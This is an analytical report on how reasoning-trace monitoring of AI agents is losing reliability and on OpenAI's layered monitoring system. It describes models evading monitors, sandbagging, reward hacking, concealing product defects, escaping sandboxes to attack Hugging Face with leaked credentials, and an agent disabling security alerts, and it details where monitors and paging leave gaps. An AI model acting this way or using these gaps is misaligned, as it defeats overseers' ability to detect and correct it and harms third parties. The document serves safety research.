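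When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its trace, Astra sometimes wrote far less. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning tokens, only tool calls. A monitor that sees only the trace has nothing to read in such runs. An empty trace could be a warning sign if honest runs of the same task nearly always contain reasoning, but honest runs of easy tasks can be short too.

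In the adversarial tests, detection depended largely on whether the misconduct had to show in Astra's actions. Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on an evaluation, without being detected. OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. A deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake, and if the trace doesn't distinguish them either, no reader of that transcript can tell them apart. Sabotage, however, eventually requires action. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks, but it seldom got past close monitoring of its actions.

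OpenAI also gave Astra a mathematics problem to solve secretly alongside its main task, one hard enough that Astra needed to reason in writing. Astra solved such problems, but a full-context monitor detected the extra work every time. This is good evidence that Astra could not hide long calculations from that monitor. However, OpenAI had instructed the monitor to look for an irrelevant mathematics task, and in deployment the form of misconduct usually isn't known in advance. The monitors in *The Oversight Gap* did much better once their instructions specified what to check.

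### How much reassurance the results offer

OpenAI found no sign of steganography (hiding a message inside seemingly unrelated text). It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

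Fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. If Sol misbehaved in 1% of tasks and the monitor caught 80% of these cases, it would flag 0.8% of tasks. If Astra misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 40% of cases, the flag rate would halve to 0.4%. A drop in detection that large is less likely if the monitor could also see Astra's actions, but the number of flags can't show whether misbehaviour or detection fell. OpenAI later added a note to the system card saying that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures alongside the limits of its monitoring.

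The inference about tasks that need little reasoning is also weaker than it looks. Bürger and colleagues found in medical diagnosis that a task can require a long trace that almost never mentions the influence a monitor is meant to detect. A harmful task could likewise require a long trace that contains nothing incriminating. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because the reasoning Astra had to write down in that test was itself the forbidden activity.

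OpenAI writes that it would soon have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour if future models show similar declines. A sceptic could reply that the decline already measured should lower that confidence now, at least for sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring of its trace better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He expects that reading traces will soon have little value where it matters most, although he accepts that monitors with access to both traces and actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts.

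### Solving problems without writing

A model can leave evidence out of its trace if it can do the work without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, they can do more in each pass through the network, so fewer tasks require them to use the trace as working memory. Researchers measure this ability by switching off the written reasoning and testing what the model can still solve.

AISI did this for Astra before its release and expressed the result as a time horizon for mathematics problems. Astra's horizon without a reasoning trace was around 30 minutes, by far the longest of any GPT model tested. AISI cautioned that it had little time for the tests and that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. A horizon for mathematics also doesn't directly measure how much planning for sabotage a model could do without writing. But if the estimate is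 even roughly right, Astra no longer needs to leave a record of its reasoning to complete many short tasks.

This matters most for monitors that read only the reasoning trace. An agent that can plan an attack without writing the plan down still has to carry it out, and a capable monitor can inspect the result. But a weaker monitor such as GPT-4o would lose the stated plans that let it oversee an agent that programs better than it does.

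### Shaping the trace on instruction

A model can also leave out evidence if it can control what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It combines more than 13,000 problems from established benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning trace, such as writing only in lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The controllability score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

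The results were reassuring at the time. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4% for control over their reasoning. The models generally understood the instruction, and they often noted in their traces that they were breaking it but continued anyway. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the models had much more control over their final outputs and that harder tasks lowered the score.

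Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce it. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten after training on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk for monitoring at that stage. It also said it did not understand why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and it began reporting them for each new frontier model as an early warning.

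A sign that they might not came in April, when METR (2026) reported that fine-tuning models on a different set of instructions about reasoning raised their controllability on CoT-Control by 5.9% on average. The two sets overlap somewhat, but the increase was still 5.0% without the most similar instruction. METR could not tell how the result would carry over to agents or long conversations.

Astra scored far higher, following the instruction 60.9% of the time on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures can be compared with one another but not directly with the March range, because they cover a single band of lengths and control depends on length. The odds of following the instruction rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra, so by this measure Astra continued a rise that began with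 Sol.

Following an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a plan. Astra was less monitorable and had more control over its reasoning, but many other things changed between the two models, so the greater control may not have caused the lower monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests from OpenAI's later research, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors.

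### What made the traces less informative

That later research is a study from 10 November 2026. In it, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, examine how four parts of a model's development affect the two abilities:

| Part of development | Effect reported |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text | Models that predict text better also reason better without a trace |
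| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase control over the trace |
| Training on text that models have written | It can increase control over the trace |

Pachocki and colleagues warn that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may be able to work without a trace and still write one, and it may be able to shape its trace but have no reason to hide anything. They nevertheless take the two proxies together as evidence that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

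The finding on pretraining is the hardest to act on. New models are more capable in large part because they predict text better, so a developer could avoid this effect only by giving up some of the improvement. By contrast, developers could choose different architectures and training data.

The finding on reinforcement learning concerns a different kind of training from the March result, which it seems to reverse. The small open model in March learned only mathematics, where nothing rewards a particular style of reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist offers a possible reason why commercial training would differ, which is that current models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools (Pachocki, 2026). Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text they train and text they leave alone. This would be another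 form of the indirect pressure that OpenAI has tried to avoid.

Astra's architecture caused the most public argument. It uses recurrent depth, in which the model passes the same text through some of its layers more than once. This lets it do more computation before it writes the next token, and enough extra computation could remove the need for a written trace. Pachocki said that the longest chain of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to greater capability. The limited depth supports OpenAI's account, but it doesn't exclude other causes, such as training data that describe how companies monitor traces. If OpenAI is right, the outlook for monitoring is worse than if the architecture were the main cause, because developers could abandon one architecture more easily than they could stop making models more capable.

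### Stronger and weaker readers

A better monitor does not always make up for less informative traces. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AISI used the newer GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor records of a security simulation where GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning.

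GPT-6.2 Astra could have ignored the trace, so it must have used it badly, perhaps by accepting a plausible explanation for an action that it would otherwise have flagged. METR saw GPT-5 and weaker monitors excuse suspicious actions in a similar way. AISI raises the possibility that models from the same family share blind spots. But Astra did much better without the trace, so a general blind spot can't explain the difference. For AISI's explanation to work, Astra would have to be too easily persuaded by reasoning written by a related model.

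The published results don't give the number of records or explain the increase. They also don't include a false positive rate, so we can't tell whether the monitor just became more lenient towards every record. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and had made a similar request to METR, so there is no monitor from another company for comparison. AISI says the restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

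A cheaper monitor has the opposite problem, because it has to follow the reasoning of a policy more capable than itself. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weak models can use strong models' traces. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They cut each trace at many points, gave the first part to a weak model, and asked it to finish the problem. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B.

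The main score, transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy over all the cuts, so a trace that lets the weak model answer after reading half of it scores higher than one that helps only at the end. The procedure resembles TRACE, Wang and colleagues' method of interrupting a policy early, except that a different model continues.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
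| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 |

The most accurate model's traces were almost the least useful to weak readers. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, or −0.37 after allowing for trace length. But Kimi K2 Thinking, also among the most accurate models, had the most useful traces. The 12 models' rankings by average accuracy and by transfer utility have a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. So the traces of more capable models are not always harder to follow, and a model's training probably matters more than its capability.

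The ranking seems solid, since it changed little when Roytburg and colleagues used a different weak model or removed the parts of traces that already contained the answer. They also found some evidence that transfer utility predicts how well weak monitors can verify mathematical and logical reasoning, with a smaller effect for reasoning that depends on facts.

But finishing a problem is easier than judging whether someone else's reasoning is sound. The transfer scores use only problems that every strong model solved, so the traces led to right answers and contained no deception. A trace could also lead a weak reader to the answer while leaving out a motive. Roytburg and colleagues excluded commercial models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the traces, so the study can't show whether Astra's traces are harder to follow than Sol's.

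### Training traces to be more informative

If traces are losing information, a developer could train the policy to restore it. Rewarding the policy for a monitor's approval tends to backfire, as OpenAI found when its policy kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose a separate training stage in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, without a monitor or examples of misconduct. This stage rewards traces that make the policy's output more predictable, using a reward from the group's earlier experiments.

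For each prompt x, the policy writes n traces and follows each with an output. The reward for trace z and its output o is

r = (1 / |o|) × [log π(o | x, z) − log((1/n) × Σ π(o | x, zₖ))]

Here π(o | x, z) is the policy's probability of producing the output after writing trace z, the sum runs over all n traces, and |o| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose n is 4 and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be zero because the trace would carry no information about it. The average of this reward over many runs estimates I(O; Z | X), the trace's information about the output.

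The training also concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of traces, because the policy could otherwise raise its average by improving traces that are already good. It also penalises the policy if the outputs that follow a given trace drift too far from what they were before. Without that penalty, the policy could make its traces predictive by giving words meanings that a monitor wouldn't know.

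Anwar and colleagues tried this on three policies whose traces had become less informative:

- GPT-OSS-120B, after training to write shorter traces.
- Qwen2.5-7B, after training on programming tasks against a monitor, which it had learned to evade.
- Another copy of GPT-OSS-120B that worked as a customer service assistant and concealed product defects. It had learned from synthetic documents that a monitor would read its reasoning and might cause its shutdown.

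For the first policy, a language model rated traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage combined. Shortening the traces had lowered the average rating on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. These ratings are weak evidence of monitorability, because in the group's earlier experiments coverage rose while the monitor became less accurate.

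The programming policy provides a more direct test, since hidden unit tests show which solutions are hacks.

| Programming policy | Hacking rate | Genuine solutions | Hacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the penalty for drift | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

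With the penalty, the share of all runs that were undetected hacks fell from about 85% to about 17%. Most of this drop came from less hacking, since the share would have fallen to about 26% even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks. Anwar and colleagues swapped traces between the old and new policies and found that the new one mostly wrote traces that the old one would also have turned into correct code. The training had therefore replaced much of the hacking instead of exposing it. Without the penalty, the policy hacked even less, but about two-thirds of its runs were neither hacks nor genuine solutions, so it had presumably become worse at programming.

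The customer service policy denied a defect in 55.6% of relevant conversations before the training and 24.5% after it. The monitor's catch rate on these denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, so undetected denials fell from about 34% of relevant conversations to less than 2%.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without degrading its traces. Two monitors of different ability read the beginning of each trace and predicted whether the model's response to a harmful request would be safe. The table shows the monitors' balanced accuracy.

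| Set of harmful requests | GPT-4.1-nano, before → after | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% |

With the original policy, replacing GPT-4.1-nano with the better monitor added 3 to 4 points. Training the policy added 3 to 10 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 5 to 11 for the better monitor. On two of the three sets, GPT-4.1-nano did better with the trained policy than the better monitor did with the original. Yan and Hewitt also gained more from improving the traces than from replacing the monitor.

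A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations instead of its text outperformed both monitors, with or without the training. On HarmBench, its balanced accuracy rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. The trace therefore still left out or obscured some information the model held internally. OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring as an alternative for Astra's successors.

A drawback of the method is that it often made traces longer. On science questions, one setting raised their average length from 71 sentences to 115. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a summary also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that traces and outputs became more consistent in every setting, but a trace can be consistent with the output without revealing a hack.

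The degraded policies were also all artificial, and none of the models in the experiments is close to Astra in capability. Anwar and colleagues haven't tested whether the gains survive later training, especially training that puts new pressure on the traces, so a developer would probably run this stage near the end. It could restore a model's habit of writing its reasoning down, but the model would still be able to reason without doing so.

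## OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, six months before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, running at maximum reasoning effort. It read everything the agent saw and did, including the reasoning trace and tool calls. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the monitoring covered tens of millions of interactions. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom and local set-ups.

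OpenAI used a compute-intensive monitor on almost every session. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor reviewed sessions after they ended, then passed suspicious ones to people. The review took up to 30 minutes. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour session, nobody would learn of it for about six hours.

OpenAI compared the monitor's flags with employee reports and found that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported and more. This is a weak test because employees report only what they happen to notice. The monitor found agents that encoded commands to get around restrictions, but it found no sabotage. That result is hard to judge without knowing what share of actual problems the monitor catches.

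### Four layers

OpenAI announced a different arrangement on 29 October, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It uses little compute on most traffic and much more on the few cases that look suspicious. NDTV Profit describes the layers, which OpenAI numbers from zero:

- **Layer 0** consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.
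- **Layer 1** is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- **Layer 2** is an investigating agent. It can read the agent's transcripts from before and after the flagged part, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment.
- **Layer 3** compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and earlier incidents. OpenAI uses it only for sensitive workloads, including training runs, evaluations and internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

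The investigators come in two kinds. Security investigators look for events that may need someone to step in, such as an agent leaving its sandbox (the isolated virtual computer where it works). Alignment investigators look for behaviour that is worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

Probes cost so little because they reuse numbers that the policy computes anyway. In the basic method that Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe, researchers collect labelled examples, record the activations at one layer of the model, and fit a logistic regression to them. For a vector of activations *a*, the probe's estimate that something is wrong is

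p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. With 10,000 activations, this takes about 10,000 multiplications per token. A reviewing model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 100 billion, before it writes any reasoning of its own. OpenAI can therefore afford to run its classifiers on every token that a model produces, as SecurityWeek reported in August.

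A probe also doesn't need the policy to write anything incriminating, which helps now that Astra's traces reveal less. But a probe learns from examples of known misbehaviour, and Diario TI's Spanish-language account of the announcement, *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds. The system therefore also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

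OpenAI skips the probes for the workloads that worry it most, frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic. The reviewing model reads all of them instead. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag so much of this traffic that they'd save little work.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* describes similar designs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which a probe screens traffic first and a language model examines what the probe flags. Those systems are designed to detect people misusing a model, so they provide little evidence about a policy that learns to evade the probe during training.

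The last two layers differ from the first two in the evidence they use as well as in effort. If a transcript looks the same whether or not an agent has reached the internet, no reader of that transcript can do better than chance at telling which happened, by Xu's argument in *The Oversight Gap*, but a network log may show it immediately.

OpenAI has also compared monitor models within this system, using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. According to Diario TI, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on the less capable GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. This supports the view that stronger monitors catch more, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had tuned the prompt for Sol, which explains part of the difference. The announcement contains no catch rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how much of it would remain if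 each model had its own tuned prompt.

### What the first layer costs in missed cases

Some invented figures show how the layers interact. Let p be the share of bad sessions that the probes flag, s the share of unflagged sessions that the system samples at random, and r the share of bad sessions that the reviewing model catches when it reads them. The share caught overall is then

(p + s × (1 − p)) × r

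If the probes flag 95% of bad sessions, the system samples 5% of the rest, and the reviewer catches 80% of the bad sessions it reads, the system catches (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) × 0.80, or about 76%, of all bad sessions. A perfect reviewer would raise this to 95.25% at most, because the remaining bad sessions never reach it. The table shows how much more this limit matters when the probes are worse.

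| Bad sessions flagged by the probes | Caught overall, reviewer at 80% | Caught overall, reviewer at 95% | Caught overall, perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76.2% | 90.5% | 95.25% |
| 60% | 49.6% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| 30% | 26.8% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| No probes, reviewer reads everything | 80.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |

A better reviewer is worthwhile when the probes work well. But if the probes flag only 30% of a new kind of misconduct, replacing a reviewer that catches 80% of the misconduct it reads with a perfect one raises the share caught by less than 7 percentage points. Having the original reviewer read everything would raise it by 53.

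Probes can still greatly reduce the number of sessions the reviewer has to read, though. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions, 100 of them bad, and the probes flag 95% of the bad ones and 10% of the rest. The reviewer reads about 14,600 sessions, including the random sample, and catches 76 of the 100 bad ones. It would catch 80 if it read all 100,000, so the developer would be paying for about 85,000 more readings to find about four more bad sessions.

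It could instead use that compute to read each selected session almost seven times. The layered system would then catch more than a single reading of everything only if the extra readings raised the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to just over 84%. That depends on why the reviewer misses problems, since the mathematics checkers gained from repeated readings mainly when their errors varied between readings.

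Screening also reduces false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the innocent sessions it reads, independently of the probes, it raises about 2,000 false alarms when it reads everything and about 290 in the layered system. The share of flags that are real rises from roughly one in 26 to roughly one in five. But the later layers also reject some real cases. If Layers 2 and 3 each keep 90% of real cases, the overall catch rate drops from 76% to 62%.

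The random sample adds only 0.2 percentage points to the catch rate in this example. It is more useful for finding out what the probes miss. The system samples one unflagged session in 20, and the reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones in that sample. Each real case found this way therefore represents about 25 that the probes missed, so even one is a reason to retrain the probes.

A bad session that the probes miss has a 4% chance of being both sampled and caught. If a new kind of misconduct occurs in 50 such sessions, the chance of catching at least one is about 87% (1 − 0.96⁵⁰), assuming the sessions are independent. Sampling may therefore be enough to detect a fault that spreads during training, but it offers little protection against one serious act.

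METR's investigation of the agents' attack on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of what the deeper layers might cost. METR used AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that this took roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. An ordinary review should cost less, because most sessions are far shorter and METR asked many questions of the same material. But at METR's rate, investigating ten million sessions would cost $3 billion, so a developer can do this kind of work only on cases that a cheaper method has already selected.

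### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's strongest claim for the new system concerns the same attack, which OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Several models were taking ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking ability, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. By 8 July, agents had found a way to send requests to the internet through that server and were using it as a message board. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the next day agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

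One agent wrote in its trace, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and noted that this was arguably unauthorised. GPT-4o could probably have understood that, but OpenAI was not running its trace monitors on these evaluations, so monitor capability made no difference. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

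OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with the strengthened monitors running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports OpenAI's view that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents "well before" they could access external services.

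A replay is a fair way to measure how early the first alert comes, because the monitor would not have changed the agents' behaviour before that alert. But OpenAI knew what was in the recording, and in August it wrote that it had used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. If those improvements went into the October system, the replay tested the system on behaviour it had already been improved to detect. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

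The published accounts also don't include the number of false alarms the system would raise on ordinary evaluations at the same settings. Agents in ExploitGym have to break into software, so even an honest attempt involves plenty of suspicious activity. An early alert would have been little use if it had arrived among dozens of false ones.

An incident in September provides better evidence because it happened during live training and OpenAI had not prepared for it. A model used DNS queries, which computers normally send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

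This account also comes from OpenAI, and one success can't establish a catch rate. The success isn't evidence about the probes, because OpenAI doesn't use them in frontier reinforcement learning. The system was most likely to succeed in this workload, where a language model reads everything and OpenAI can call someone at any hour.

OpenAI has since added monitoring that was missing in July. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation involving models at least as capable as Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed.

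### The wait for a check

The reviewer can't flag an action until it reads about it, however capable it is. In frontier training and internal Codex use, it reads at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window. An agent can work for a long time between these points, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. High-priority alerts typically reach a responder within another 15 minutes. If the responder then takes three minutes to start, as in September, up to 48 minutes pass, plus the time the automated review takes, before a person first looks at the action.

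That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took days to get from the package server to Hugging Face. It would be too late to stop an agent from deleting a database or publishing a secret. A stronger monitor doesn't shorten the wait for the next check, and a monitor that reasons for longer adds to the delay.

OpenAI could instead make the agent wait for approval before it acts. Blockchain News reported in March that the company planned to move towards doing this for high-risk actions. Checking every action would be slow. If a session has 500 actions and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks add nearly three hours. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and will sometimes be wrong. For harm that takes only minutes, OpenAI has to rely more on model alignment, sandboxing and blocking, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists as safeguards alongside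 monitoring.

Another reason OpenAI keeps the monitor separate from the training run is to avoid teaching the policy to hide misconduct, as penalties did in the company's earlier experiments. When a training sample triggers the monitor, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged, so training doesn't have to stop for each investigation. But if a hack earned a high reward, the run keeps reinforcing it until someone fixes the task or stops the run.

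### The wait for a person

Diario TI reports that false alarms are too frequent for OpenAI to use round-the-clock paging on all workloads. Only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from other traffic do so during working hours, except for internal Codex use, where OpenAI has switched paging off.

This matters for the replay because the July agents were taking an evaluation, not training. If the alert had come at 7 p.m. on a Friday under the October rules, and working hours resumed at 9 a.m. on Monday, the page would have waited 62 hours, about twice the warning time that OpenAI reports. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically, which might have stopped the agents anyway, but the published accounts don't establish whether this alert would have paused theirs.

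Since August, OpenAI has expected responders to a serious alert to pause the flagged activity if they can't show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. That rule depends on someone being there to apply it, so the company is now working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Each false alarm would then interrupt research, so the safeguard is practical only if they are rare.

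If more compute or a stronger model reduced the monitor's false alarms, as extra tokens did for OpenAI's code reviewer, the company could page people at night and pause more workloads automatically. It would then respond to problems faster, a benefit that a catch rate on recorded transcripts doesn't measure.

Customers get a version of the system with less human involvement. For some external uses of OpenAI's most capable models, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and companies can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's reviewers don't routinely see these cases. Some customers have agreements that OpenAI will not retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

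Alerts can also fail to reach the security team after a monitor detects a problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. It apparently wasn't trying to hide anything, but the security team would have lost the alerts either way.

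People can also have the evidence and not act on it. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the package server failed in early July, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed. Within days, the agents had built another message board.
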